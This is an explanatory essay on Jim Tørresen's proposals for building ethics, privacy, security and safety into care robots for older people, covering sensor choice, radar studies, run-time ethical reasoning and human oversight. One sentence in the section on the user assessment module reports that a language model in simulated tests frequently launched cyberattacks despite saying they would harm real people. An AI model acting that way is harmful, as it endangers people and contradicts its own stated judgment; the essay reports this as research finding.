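# Jim Tørresen on building ethics and safety into autonomous robots and AI

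## Who is Jim Tørresen, and what does he propose?

Jim Tørresen (often spelled Torresen in his English-language papers) is a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo, where he leads the Robotics and Intelligent Systems group. Much of the group's work concerns care robots that monitor or assist people, mostly older people living at home. Since at least 2014 he has also argued that the people who develop such robots should deal with ethical problems before they arise, and that the robots will need some ability to judge for themselves what is acceptable.

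Tørresen chairs the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society committee whose *Robot Ethics* page places the field roughly where applied ethics and robotics meet, with autonomous robots as its main concern. An autonomous system chooses its own actions, at least for a while, without a person directing each step. In *AI Ethical challenges and considerations*, the slides for a conference tutorial, Torresen (2024) explains this with the standard robotics division of a robot's work into sensing, thinking and acting. Sensors take in the surroundings, AI software works out what to do, and motors and mechanical parts do it. A care robot might register that someone has got up from a chair, predict that she is heading for the kitchen, and roll out of her way.

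A remote-controlled robot can have exactly the same sensors and motors as an autonomous one, but a human does the thinking. Autonomy can also be partial. For cars, Tørresen's slides reproduce the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, which runs from level 0, where the system only issues warnings, to level 5, where no human needs to intervene. He connects his ethical worries to the same picture of the robot. They are privacy, security, safety, and the possibility that people who have robots around them may see less of other people.

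### From computer hardware to care robots

Tørresen worked in electronics before he turned to ethics. According to the biography in the University of Oslo's *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities within Computational Intelligence System Development* (2022), he earned a doctorate in computer architecture in Trondheim in 1996, designed hardware for a telecommunications firm and an aviation firm, and joined the university in 1999. The University of Oslo's *Jim Tørresen* profile lists his interests as biologically inspired algorithms, robotics and programmable logic (chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture). One of its keywords is "evolvable hardware", a field in which researchers use a search process modelled on evolution to find circuits that work.

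Tørresen saw early how such ambitions can fail. In *Future Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a lecture text, Tørresen (2014) recalls meeting the researcher Hugo de Garis near Kyoto in 1994. De Garis wanted to build a brain in hardware. His machine had 72 programmable chips and was supposed to simulate 75 million neurons and control a robot cat. The project ended without demonstrating any brain function. Tørresen thinks this was probably because the custom machine was hard to get working and the learning methods did not scale. This failure may be one reason he is reluctant to say when a breakthrough will come.

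In 2013 he published a book in Norwegian on AI for general readers, which already covered the ethics of AI. From 2015 to 2021 his group ran a care-robot project on systems that sense, learn and predict what an older person at home is about to do. In 2019 the group joined the university's private-law department in a project on the vulnerabilities that robots introduce, and in 2020 it began another on robots that forecast events and vary how long they deliberate before responding.

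Tørresen's best-known statement of his ethical views is a 2018 review article, and he has also presented them in talks and tutorials. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Tørresen (2019) presented them at a health conference in the Norwegian town of Bodø. By 2021 his group was giving tutorials on the subject at the main robotics conferences, according to a University of Oslo list. His biography listed 10 tutorials of all kinds in 2022, and Umeå University's lecture notice, *Interdisciplinary AI and robotics research spanning from psychology to law* (2024), put the number at about 30.

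### The two-part thesis

In *A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* (2018), Torresen asks engineers to foresee ethical problems, guard against misuse and let people inspect how a system works. He also asks that advanced autonomous systems make some ethical decisions themselves, to reduce the risk of unwanted behaviour.

His later versions credit the 2018 article but differ slightly from it. The 2024 slides refer to "designers, procurers and users", where the article referred to engineers. Including procurers, who buy the system, matters a good deal in home care because a municipality may well choose the robot. A well-designed robot can still do harm if the municipality buys it for the wrong people or to cut visits.

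Tørresen illustrates the need for inspection with an example from *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A bank's AI system turns down a loan application. The applicant suspects racial bias, and the bank replies that race is not among the inputs and that nobody can analyse the program anyway. Inspection might show that the decision was based on the applicant's home address, which had almost the same effect as using race. Excluding race from the inputs would not prevent this, so someone must be able to inspect the system.

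Tørresen has also become more specific about what the machines should do. In his 2024 slides, ethical decision-making by the system means deciding when to contact a human and when to stop. This task is much narrower than general moral reasoning, and a reader can accept it without believing that a machine could ever be a moral agent.

Tørresen used a story from *Moral Machines* in 2014, 2018 and 2024 to explain why ethics should be built into the machines themselves. In the story, automated trading systems push up the price of oil, and a program that controls electricity supply switches to coal to keep prices down. The coal plants cannot run at full production for long and explode, causing a power failure over a wide area. The power failure sets off terror alarms at an airport, and aircraft collide. Different teams had programmed the systems separately, and no person intervened between one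 automatic decision and the next.

The story supports the case for ethical machines less than it seems to. Tørresen responds to it by proposing a mechanism that automatically limits a system's behaviour and tells an operator when a human should check it. A fuse also limits a system automatically, but people don't call it ethical. The case for a more sophisticated mechanism is stronger in a private home, where the right time to intervene depends on who the person is and what they want.

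### Three points at which to act

In the abstract for their 2022 tutorial, Tørresen and the computer scientist Xin Yao wrote that countermeasures can be taken when a system is designed, when a user decides where and when to apply it, and while it is in use. They added that, during use, the system needs some ethical reasoning of its own if it operates autonomously. The University of Oslo published almost the same abstract for their 2024 tutorial.

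Ethics by design is a common term for dealing with ethical problems while planning and building a system. Safety by design is narrower and means reducing the chance of physical harm through the robot's body, sensing and control, not only through rules for its users. Neither term appears in the tutorial abstracts, but much of what Tørresen recommends fits under them.

Suppose an 84-year-old woman lives alone, has fallen once, and wants to stay in her flat. Her municipality is considering giving her a mobile robot that can fetch things, remind her of appointments and call for help. The case is invented, but most of it comes from examples in several of Tørresen's texts.

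**At design time**, the engineers choose the sensors, and Tørresen would like them to favor types that record less identifying information than an ordinary camera. They also choose how fast the arm moves. His slides present this as a trade-off between slowness and sloppiness, and in the 2018 review he remarks that few people would accept a robot that hits them or one that is too slow. The engineers should not count on the woman reading a manual. People act largely by intuition, as he told his audience at Umeå University, and a robot designed without regard for this will be less safe. To learn what older people do and want, his group worked with residents of care facilities in Oslo and Eindhoven and revised its designs after each round of tests.

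Whoever decides where and when to use the robot has different questions to answer, such as whether it should go into the woman's bedroom, be on at night, or let her son look in from his office. In the review, Tørresen accepts that older people may welcome video monitoring by relatives if they can tell when and how it happens. He also observes that a robot is easier to predict in a known and limited environment, so keeping this one inside the flat is a safety measure that costs nothing. He thinks politicians should decide whether the municipality may then send fewer carers, weighing the woman's independence against possible loneliness.

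The scheme is also least developed here. In the abstract, "a user" decides, but in home care the municipality pays, the son has opinions, and the woman herself may have had little say. Tørresen's later list of designers, procurers and users includes these people but doesn't specify whose decision counts when they disagree.

Some decisions can only be made while the robot is operating. For example, a home robot might find a woman sitting on the bathroom floor, and she might say that she is fine and that it must not tell anyone. Tørresen's guideline in the review requires a home robot to report medically important information, but also requires that the person be able to keep her privacy, and here the two requirements conflict. No designer or buyer could have decided the case beforehand, because it depends on how she looks, what she says and what happened last time. The robot has to judge whether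 to call someone. Tørresen suggests handling this with a separate component, outside the robot's ordinary control, that considers the current context.

Decisions made early limit what can happen later. If the engineers don't fit an ordinary camera, the son cannot watch his mother through one, and the robot may have less information when it finds her on the floor. A designer using Tørresen's timetable therefore has to consider all three points together, which the plain list does not make obvious.

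### His attitude to AI risk

Tørresen has stayed fairly calm about the larger fears surrounding AI. In 2014, and again word for word in 2018, he called misuse "probably a far greater danger than the technology itself getting out of control". His examples are the Melissa virus, which overloaded the e-mail systems of several large companies in 1999, and a burglar who might one day reprogram somebody's household robot. He argues that technology has not yet caused a global catastrophe, and that even Chernobyl and Fukushima resulted from human and mechanical failure, not from control systems going wrong.

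That record is weak evidence about machines that choose their own actions, because few have existed. Tørresen himself reported in 2018 on a survey in which 170 AI researchers put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from superintelligence at about one in three, though he added that expert forecasts are often wrong. Treating misuse as nearly the whole problem also conflicts somewhat with his own thesis, because passwords and laws would then prevent most of the harm, and there would be less need for a robot that can tell when to stop.

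He comes closer to the question of control in an undated interview with the Norwegian magazine Innomag, where he describes himself as "more optimistic than pessimistic" about AI in the long term because it lets technology adapt to its users, who until now have had to adapt to it. His optimism depends on protecting systems against misuse and not taking humans out of the loop too quickly where autonomous systems interact. Asked for the biggest ethical issues in robotics, he named how much autonomy a robot should have, and said that politicians as well as designers must decide this. His 2024 slides mention the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on leaving Google. They also list human extinction, with a question mark, among the possible risks before turning to care robots.

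His most recent texts continue in the same direction. The IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Workshop on Ethical Considerations in Robotics and Automation (WECRA)* (2025), for which Tørresen was the main contact, dealt with privacy, security, safety, human autonomy and the diversity of users. Its programme text also mentions job losses and workers' mental health, but not the loss of control over AI. In December 2025, *Robot Ethics*, by Torresen, Laschi and colleagues (2025), introduced a special issue of a robotics magazine. It begins with robots moving from laboratories and factories into homes, workplaces and public spaces, and the ethical and legal issues that follow. Tørresen is also among the organisers of a second workshop on robot ethics, listed in IEEE ICRA's *Workshops & Tutorials* (2026), the programme of a large robotics conference. Since 2018 his collaborators have changed,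 and the titles now mention law and users' views alongside ethics. Because he wrote these texts with others, they are not evidence of his private opinion on AI risk in general.

Tørresen also consistently treats ethical problems as research opportunities. He states this outright in the tutorial abstracts, and in the 2024 slides he turns most of the worries into projects, such as better sensors, data processing inside the robot and systems that can explain themselves. This is an attractive way to present ethics to engineers, who might otherwise hear only a list of prohibitions, but it suits some problems better than others. In the slides, he offers no technical solution to the danger that older people will have less human contact. He says that politicians and society shape the development as much as technology providers do, and that researchers can contribute to a balanced public discussion.

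### What his work consists of

Tørresen's proposals are scattered over short pieces, not set out as a single method with steps to follow and a test at the end. The 2025 guest editorial is three pages long. A 2023 conference paper he wrote with Diana Saplacan, Adel Baselizadeh and Tobias Mahler is four pages long and discusses the trade-offs between a machine's performance and ethical and legal demands. Much of the rest is slides and workshop announcements, where a whole argument may get a single line.

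His group's experiments are more solid but narrower. His University of Oslo profile lists, among others, a study of how older adults react to a robot's handshake, one that used pupil size to gauge how much mental effort a robot's behaviour required of people, and one on matching a robot's speed to that of the person walking with it. Each can help a designer with one choice. Testing the timetable itself would mean comparing robots whose makers, buyers and users had followed it with robots where they had not, and these experiments do not make that comparison.

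## How would he make a care robot private, secure and safe?

Most of Tørresen's practical measures came from three Oslo projects: MECS (Multimodal Elderly Care Systems), VIROS (Vulnerability in the Robot Society) and PIRC (Predictive and Intuitive Robot Companion). MECS aimed to develop a robot that would raise the alarm itself when something was wrong. According to the University of Oslo's *About the project*, one VIROS hypothesis was that moving robots from factories into homes forces designers and regulators to rethink security, privacy and safety. The team wanted to assess all three together.

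Assessing privacy, security and safety together is sensible, because fixing a problem with one often makes another worse. A robot that learns its owner's habits will probably get in her way less, but it has to watch her to learn them.

### Privacy

A care robot has to collect data about a person all day to be useful, and somebody may then steal, leak or misuse that data. In his 2019 talk, and again in 2024, Tørresen proposed that designers choose sensors that capture less private information and that the robot process the data itself instead of sending it over the internet.

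He also expects a mobile robot to be more private than sensors fixed in every room, because it can adapt where and when it watches. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018), a paper from the MECS project, adds that a person can at least see where a robot is, while the sensors of a "smart home" may be out of sight.

Schulz and colleagues explain that many social robots send their sensor data to other computers because this gives them more computing power than their size and batteries allow. A robot that keeps its data inside needs a better computer or a simpler program. Local processing also leaves open what happens to data that developers have already used for training. A woman can ask the robot to delete last Tuesday's recordings, but if a model has already been trained on them, deleting them does not undo the training.

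### A fall in the bathroom

Suppose the 84-year-old woman with the municipal robot falls in her bathroom at night, with the door shut and the light off.

An ordinary camera would give the clearest answer if the light were on. A nurse could see from the picture whether the woman was bleeding. The camera would also record her face and quite possibly her naked body, and anyone who got the footage could recognise her.

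A thermal camera measures heat, so it works in the dark. In 2018 Tørresen and his colleague Md. Zia Uddin published work on using one to recognise activities in the dark, which Tørresen shows in his 2024 slides. Thermal and depth cameras show how someone moves without the details of the face, and Schulz and colleagues cite earlier researchers who used thermal sensors to detect falls in toilets. But the nurse would learn less from such a picture, and the camera would still have to be inside the bathroom.

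Ultra-wideband radar sends out very short radio pulses and measures the echoes, without producing a photograph. It can detect movements as small as breathing from several metres away, even through a wall, so the robot could stay in the hall. But shutting the door would no longer stop it from sensing the woman.

Members of the same project disagreed about how much this matters. In a 2021 conference summary on a University of Oslo project page, the doctoral student Farzan Majeed Noori described the radar as free of the privacy issues that cameras have. Schulz and colleagues had argued three years earlier that such a sensor takes away a person's chance to negotiate whether the robot detects her. Their argument is stronger. Radar records less about her appearance, but it can record her location and breathing in rooms where a camera would see nothing. If she lives alone, the data can be linked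 to her without an image of her face.

They suggest that the robot could use the radar only when it has trouble finding her, signal with a light or sound that the radar is on, and leave once it has found her. She could also switch the sensors off for a limited time, like pressing the snooze button on an alarm clock. If she falls while the sensors are off, she may have to wait for help until they come back on.

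### What the radar tests showed

Noori, Uddin and Tørresen (2021), in *Ultra-Wideband Radar-Based Activity Recognition Using Deep Learning*, mounted a radar on a mobile robot, kept it 1.5 to 2 metres from their volunteers and recorded five activities in a laboratory. They reduced each radar frame to a smaller set of features and fed these to a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that uses information from earlier in a sequence. The network was 99.6% accurate in five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeating until each part has served as the test.

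The 99.6% result depends a good deal on how they divided the data. If recordings of the same volunteer are in both the training and test sets, the network has already been trained on that person's build and way of moving, so the score is weak evidence of how it would perform for a new user. The abstract mentions "new inputs" and the five folds, but no separation by person.

The choice of activities is a bigger problem for the bathroom case. A later radar paper, *Therapeutic Exercise Recognition Using a Single UWB Radar*, describes what appears to be this experiment and lists lying, sitting on a bed with the legs up, sitting with the legs on the floor, standing and walking, but not falling. Even at 99.6% accuracy, a robot that made one judgement a minute for 16 hours would get about four wrong each day, if its errors were spread evenly. Those errors would be tolerable in an activity diary,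 but a family would soon unplug a robot that raised four false alarms a day.

Noori's 2021 conference summary describes a test that comes closer to an emergency. Volunteers sat on a sofa, exercised until their heart rate passed 140 beats a minute, and then lay on the floor in front of the sensors until it returned to normal. Two kinds of network distinguished "normal" from "abnormal" with 95% and 98% accuracy. However, the abnormal cases differed from the normal ones in posture, position and heart rate, so a network could have done well by detecting only that someone was lying down. The test also included no falls, and an older woman who has been on the floor for an hour may not have a raised heart rate.

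More recent work by others makes the problem of unfamiliar people look solvable. In *Fine-Grained Human Activity Recognition in Domestic Settings Using Ultra-Wideband Radar*, Raza, Mehmood and colleagues (2026) recorded nine activities from 30 people and tested their networks on five who were not in the training data. Their best single model reached 97.16%, although seven of the activities, such as eating and reading, took place in the same chair and differed only in small movements. But the volunteers were healthy, aged 18 to 45 and always two metres from the radar, and again none of the activities was a fall. They also ran all the analysis in the cloud and used the small computer beside the radar only for recording. The study therefore supports Tørresen's choice of sensor but does not test his other privacy measure, local processing.

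### How little data is enough?

The 2024 slides describe a conflict between maximising data for machine learning and minimising it for privacy. His 2023 paper with Saplacan, Baselizadeh and Mahler, *Machine Excellence Tradeoffs to Ethical and Legal Perspectives*, discusses a similar conflict.

Developers want recordings of more people to help a system cope with someone new, and more detail about each person to give it more clues. Less-intrusive sensors reduce the detail but not the number of people recorded. The volunteers who provide training data may still be filmed. For his doctoral thesis, Noori put an ordinary camera on the robot next to the radar, because a network could learn to interpret the radar echoes only once it had been established what the volunteers were doing.

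The group's best evidence that a system can work with very little data comes from a mental health study that didn't involve a robot. In *Adherence Forecasting for Guided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2022), Côté-Allard, Pham, Tørresen and two colleagues tried to predict which patients would drop out of an online treatment for depression, panic disorder or social anxiety. Their network used only whether a patient had logged in each day and for how long, and no diagnoses, questionnaires or anything the patients wrote.

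The data covered 342 patients, of whom 101 counted as dropouts because they connected for more than a minute fewer than eight times over 56 days. The researchers designed the network on 100 patients and tested it on the other 242. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of staying patients and the percentage of dropouts that the network identified correctly. This measure does not reward a program for always predicting the more common outcome. Predicting that everybody would stay would be right for about 70% of these patients, but would give a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

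The network beat chance after 7 days, passed 65% on day 11 and passed 70% on day 20, about a third of the way through. An older study found that clinicians become willing to act on a prediction at 65 to 70%. An earlier team that used patients' weekly symptom ratings reached 63% after two weeks and 71% after six, although it was predicting a slightly different outcome, whether treatment would fail.

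The network's prediction is itself a pattern of logins, so the result does not show that it can predict who will get better. Côté-Allard and colleagues also point out that once therapists act on a warning, some of the patients it concerns will stay because of it, and the data for the next version of the model will no longer show what would have happened without it. They warn that relying on the forecast alone could leave some patients unnoticed because the training data included few people like them.

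Still, this is a good way to approach the conflict. Because login times alone give a useful forecast, anyone who wants to collect more sensitive data now has to show that the improvement justifies the loss of privacy. A fall detector needs to be tested the same way, with several sensors recording the same events so that developers can see how many alarms they lose for each gain in privacy. The Oslo floor test recorded depth and thermal images alongside the radar, but the preliminary analysis used only the radar.

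### Security

Tørresen worries that someone could steal the sensor data or take over the robot, much as malware takes over a computer. In the 2019 talk he also mentions unauthorised access under safety, since whoever controls the robot's arm can hurt the person beside it.

His first countermeasure is to use ordinary passwords and authentication (checking that a person or device is who or what it claims to be). The second is what he calls a user assessment module, the separate component that judges the context.

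Passwords are harder to use in a home than in an office. Different carers come on different days, the son wants access from his office, and a woman lying on the floor cannot type. Somebody therefore has to decide which functions work without a password, and an attacker will try those first. Tørresen's slides give less support for security than for his other concerns, and they include no security experiment comparable to those on sensors. They do ask whether developers now put more effort into protecting systems against attacks than into recovering from malfunctions. The question is fair because a robot that freezes in the bathroom doorway blocks it whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction.

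### Safety, and the robot that is too slow

Robots are coming physically much closer to people than people are used to, and Tørresen describes a trade-off between a robot's size, performance and safety. He recommends soft materials and a system that adapts to the user's daily activities and preferences. The joints can also be soft. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a study by other researchers, older adults walked beside a robot, held its wrist, linked arms with it or rested a forearm on it. Its arms had elastic joints, which reduce the risk of injury but usually make an arm harder to position exactly.

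*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) distinguishes physical safety from psychological safety, which means freedom from harms such as stress and discomfort. For frail residents, a sudden fright could also be a physical danger, because it might cause a fall even if the robot never touches them. Padding the robot would not prevent this.

A care robot can be unsafe if it moves too slowly as well as too quickly, a trade-off Tørresen calls "sloppy vs too slow". A robot that acts quickly with little checking may knock over the glass or the woman. A robot that works out every movement with great care may take so long that she gets up and fetches the glass herself, taking the risk it was meant to spare her.

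PIRC tries to get around this by letting the robot change its response time. In *Predictive and Intuitive Robot Companion (PIRC)*, Tørresen (2021) borrows psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (reading a billboard) and slow, effortful thinking (working out 17 × 24). People do most everyday things the fast way. When something goes wrong, they slow down and reason, and the next time they may handle the same problem without much thought (University of Oslo, *Predictive and Alert Systems*).

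Tørresen gives two examples of how a machine might do this. One is another team's ball-throwing robot. Its fast system used a simple formula to turn the distance from the basket into a throwing speed and angle, and its slow system used more complicated equations and a memory. The other is Peter Norstein's 2020 master's thesis from Tørresen's group. Norstein's program first checks whether it has encountered a task before. If so, it applies the behaviour it learned then; otherwise, it searches for a new behaviour and stores it under a label for that task. The method works well when similar tasks have similar labels.

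The fast route to a decision is safe only if the robot can tell when a situation is new. This is a serious condition in a home, where some new situations look almost exactly like old ones. For example, the way to the kitchen may be the same as yesterday except for a walking stick on the floor. A robot can also decide quickly without moving quickly, and it may be safest if it moves gently but stops at once.

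Quick decisions might also be harder to inspect afterwards. *Humans have one characteristic that AI and robots are far from having*, a University of Oslo article about Marieke van Otterdijk's attempt to give robots intuition, gives the example of a fire commander who ordered his team out of a building and could not explain why at the time. Tørresen wants people to be able to find out how a robot reached its decision, so an intuitive robot would at least need to record what triggered the decision. In 2021, one of PIRC's research questions was whether people benefit from a robot with an adaptive response time.

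### What older people wanted

The group's rounds of testing with residents of care facilities are a form of participatory design, which involves future users in developing the robot. MECS began without a particular robot, so the researchers first asked older people what a robot was to them. According to *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023), a review of 20 projects, these people were reluctant to use large robots or ones that would keep them under surveillance. After trying several small robots, they preferred machines that would serve or assist them over "care" or "safety alarm" robots that monitored their health. Some were willing to have an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner for a longer study.

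This was an awkward finding for a project whose main goal was a safety alarm robot. It suggests that a better sensor solves only part of the privacy problem, since some people object to the monitoring itself. But in interviews by Schulz and colleagues, some older people admitted they needed help and would accept some monitoring to get it. A robot that fetches things and also detects falls might suit both groups, provided they are told about the fall detection.

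The group has also studied how people perceive robots. Trenton Schulz borrowed a rule from film animation, "slow in, slow out", and had a robot speed up and brake gradually instead of moving at a constant speed. People in a pilot study noticed the difference, and his doctoral thesis, summarised on the University of Oslo's project page, concludes that such techniques may help people feel safer. That is a benefit, but it could also make someone less careful near a robot that is no safer than before. In Eindhoven, Tørresen and colleagues compared how older and younger people perceived a humanoid robot called Pepper. This is useful because healthy younger adults, like those in the 2026 radar study, do not represent well the people who would live with a care robot.

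Participatory design fits a robot to the people who take part, while universal design aims to make it work for everyone else too, including people with disabilities. Architects applied the principles of universal design to buildings before web designers took them up. According to the University of Oslo, a 2022 tutorial that Tørresen helped to organise presented them as an ethical charter for robots. A partnership that includes his group has planned a test of whether a robot meets such principles, which the University of Oslo's *Project description* compares to WCAG, the accessibility guidelines for websites. In the bathroom example, a small light that shows when the radar is on does not protect anyone who cannot see it, and a spoken "Are you all right?" is no use to a woman who has taken out her hearing aids for the night.

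### Human contact

Tørresen's fourth concern is that older people will see less of other people. The pressure to use robots comes partly from an ageing population. According to United Nations figures in his slides, people over 80 made up 1.7% of the world's population in 2015 and will make up 4.5% in 2050, while the share aged 15 to 59 will fall from 61.7% to 57.2%. That is about 36 people of roughly working age for each person over 80 in 2015, and about 13 in 2050.

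In the 2019 talk, he answers hopefully that robots could do the manual work in a home, so that carers have time to sit down and talk. He adds that if robots take over jobs, relatives may have more free time and could spend some of it with older family members. This second argument is weak, because someone who has lost a job to a robot may well be looking for another one, perhaps in another town.

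The first argument depends on who gets the hours that the robot saves. If a robot saves a carer 30 minutes, the municipality can leave that time with the woman or give it to the next client, and the robot's design doesn't determine which. Tørresen accepts this, and leaves it to politicians and society to decide, "including on the staffing" of elderly care. But he ends the talk by asking for at least as much focus on better quality of life as on cutting costs. In the 2024 slides, he asks whether people would like a robot's help to stay independent in personal care, eating and transport. He answers yes for himself, depending on how easy it is to use, how well it works and, to some extent, what it looks like.

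## Should the robot make ethical decisions itself, and when should a person take over?

Tørresen wants the robot to make ethical judgments itself while it is operating, which is called run-time ethical reasoning. For example, it would decide what to do when a woman on the bathroom floor asks it to keep quiet about her fall, a problem that softer joints and less-intrusive sensors don't solve. In his 2019 talk, the robot would use this reasoning only to decide when to contact the caregiver, but he later added the choice to stop.

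Calling the son at night may bring him across town for nothing. But if the robot helps the woman to her feet itself, it cannot simply stop halfway, because she might fall again. Somebody has to work out a safe way to stop each task, which here probably means lowering her gently to the floor.

### The user assessment module

The user assessment module is the closest Tørresen's work comes to a design. It gets one line in the 2019 slides and almost the same line in the 2024 slides, with a pointer to an "ethical reasoning engine". He doesn't explain why he lists it under security. One possible reason is that if a burglar used a stolen password to tell the robot at 3 a.m. to unlock the front door, a component outside the burglar's control could detect that the order makes no sense. But "user assessment" could just as well mean assessing how the woman is doing.

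Tørresen doesn't give enough detail for a programmer to build the module for the woman on the floor. He doesn't specify the rules, so it is unclear whether her wish for silence outweighs a possible broken hip. He also doesn't say whether the module gets the raw radar signal or only the robot's conclusion that she has fallen, which may be wrong. Nor does he say how likely an injury must be before the robot calls, or who decides if the woman says no, her son says yes and the night nurse is busy.

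Neither set of slides shows a prototype, and in 2024 the module was still on his list of future work. His 2018 review gives a little more detail on method, listing three approaches from *Moral Machines*: formal logic, learning from examples of ethical and unethical behaviour, and simulating what happens under different ethical strategies. Tørresen expected future systems to combine programmed rules with machine learning, and he wanted ethicists and philosophers to help formulate them. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, starts from a similar idea but concentrates on how to design and implement such a module, without supplying fixed moral standards.

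Whatever method it uses, the module must be able to block an action as well as assess it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a language model frequently launched cyberattacks even where it stated, when asked directly, that they would harm real people.

### How much moral ability does the job need?

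Tørresen teaches the philosopher James Moor's 2006 scale of four kinds of ethical agent. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) explain the scale with examples in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. An ethical-impact agent merely has effects that people can judge, like an assembly-line robot that puts a worker out of a job. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft's autopilot, has no ethics in its software, but its engineers designed it to avoid bad outcomes. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning when it decides. A full ethical agent can make moral judgements and justify them, and at present only humans qualify, partly because they have consciousness and free will.

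Some of what Tørresen asks for needs only an implicit ethical agent. If engineers program the robot to call for help whenever someone has been on the floor for two minutes without answering, the robot just follows a timer, and the engineers made the ethical decision when they chose that rule. The robot becomes an explicit ethical agent if it weighs the person's wish for privacy against the risk of injury, and may decide differently on different nights. His guideline that a home robot should report medical problems and also protect privacy seems to require an explicit ethical agent, though it does not require a full one.

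Tolmeijer and colleagues found 48 explicit ethical agents that researchers had either implemented or described in enough detail to build. The main reason for wanting one in a home, according to *Machine ethics in care*, is that a system that no carer supervises all the time will sometimes face a morally relevant situation alone.

### The medicine-reminder robot

One of the few such machines in Tørresen's review is a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson presented it in their 2010 *Scientific American* article "Robot Be Good". The robot, a small humanoid called Nao, could find the patient, bring her the medicine, talk to her and e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor.

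The robot has a duty to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, prevent the harm that missing it could cause, and respect her autonomy. These duties conflict when she refuses the medicine. If the robot nags her or tells the doctor too early, it violates her autonomy, but if it gives up, she may come to harm.

The doctor first enters when the patient should take the dose, the greatest harm that could result from missing it, and how long that harm would take to occur. The doctor also enters the greatest benefit of taking it and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, and these levels change over time. It reminds the patient once doing so becomes preferable to leaving her alone. It contacts the doctor only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

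The Andersons used machine learning to find the principle behind these choices. They gave a program cases in which people had already judged what was right, and it derived a general principle. Under this principle, the robot should challenge the patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. All the learning took place during design, so the robot did not change its principle in the patient's home.

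If a woman refuses a vitamin pill, the robot would probably accept her refusal, because the doctor has entered almost no harm from missing it. If she refuses an epilepsy drug in the same way, the robot would probably send an e-mail, because the doctor has entered that missing it could soon cause serious harm.

This robot has a rule, a list of inputs, a point at which to call, and a person to receive the call, all of which Tørresen's module lacks. It is also easy to inspect, since anybody can read the principle and check the doctor's figures. However, the Andersons assume that the patient is an adult and competent to decide. The woman on the bathroom floor may have hit her head, so her competence may be in doubt. A doctor also cannot enter the figures in advance for a fall that nobody saw.

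The Andersons would not let machines make decisions in situations where ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object to this kind of rule because deciding not to act is also a moral decision. They are right in the bathroom example, where a robot that declines to decide also fails to call for help.

### Robots that simulate what would happen

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, has worked on robots that predict the results of several possible actions before choosing one. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he defends this approach on practical grounds, because a robot can estimate consequences, while it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or virtues. The Andersons had built their robot around duties, but they needed a doctor to supply the figures.

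Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested the approach with two Nao robots, one of which stood in for a human. There were two buttons on the floor, and only the assistant robot knew which was correct. About once a second, it considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It inferred the "human's" goal from her direction of movement, predicted where both of them would end up after each action, and gave each result a score:

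score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the human's final position and the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 if she ends up on the wrong button and about 0.92 if she ends up half a metre from it. When the scores of the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2, the robot took the best one. It waved and pointed when she headed for the wrong button, and otherwise left her alone.

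The method doesn't need figures from a doctor, but it depends on accurate prediction. This robot assumed that a person always goes where it points, which is a poor assumption about a woman who has just told it not to interfere.

Tørresen also cites *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), in which Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used model checking, an automated way to check a program's possible behaviours, to verify that a model of such a system chose actions that kept humans safe when it could. But they wrote that their language for ranking people and outcomes was too simple for many situations, especially the conflict between privacy and reporting in home robots. Somebody else also had to set the ethical priorities beforehand, so verification can show that a robot follows its priorities but not whether those priorities are right.

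### Why people must be able to see what went wrong

The University of Oslo has a TIAGo, a one-armed robot on wheels, that plays Connect Four. Euronews (2025) reported that it sometimes smashes the board. Tørresen's colleague Kai Olav Ellefsen explained that the robot "will misunderstand something".

To repair the robot, its engineers have to find out what went wrong. The camera may have misread a disc, the arm may be a few centimetres from where the software calculates it to be, or the planning program may have chosen a bad movement. Each fault needs a different repair, and an engineer who saw only the smashed board could easily fix the wrong one. This is Tørresen's main argument for inspectability. In the 2018 review, he wanted people to be able to find the cause of a strange or incorrect action and correct the system so that it does not happen again. In 2024 he gave the same purpose for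 explainable AI, meaning systems that can show people why they produced a result.

### Asking first, watching, and investigating afterwards

Human oversight can mean that the robot asks a person before it acts, that a person monitors it while it acts, or that people investigate after something has gone wrong. These kinds of oversight need different equipment, and Tørresen does not separate them clearly.

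A robot outside a closed bathroom door can ask a person before it acts, as long as someone answers in time. Monitoring requires an attentive person who can intervene. The 2018 review repeats a recommendation that an operator should be able to limit a robot's autonomy, but a night nurse responsible for thirty homes will not be watching any one of them closely. An investigation requires records kept by the robot, and the review also recommends a "black box" like an aircraft's.

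Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, use a fictional case to show how such a record might help. An elderly woman called Rose climbs on a chair, falls in her kitchen and lies there until a neighbour finds her. Her care robot, which should have called for help, is wandering around the flat.

The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner, and read the robot's black box. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall. But it had been losing its wireless connection to the hub that linked it to her home's sensors, and repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its own sensors. Rose had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet.

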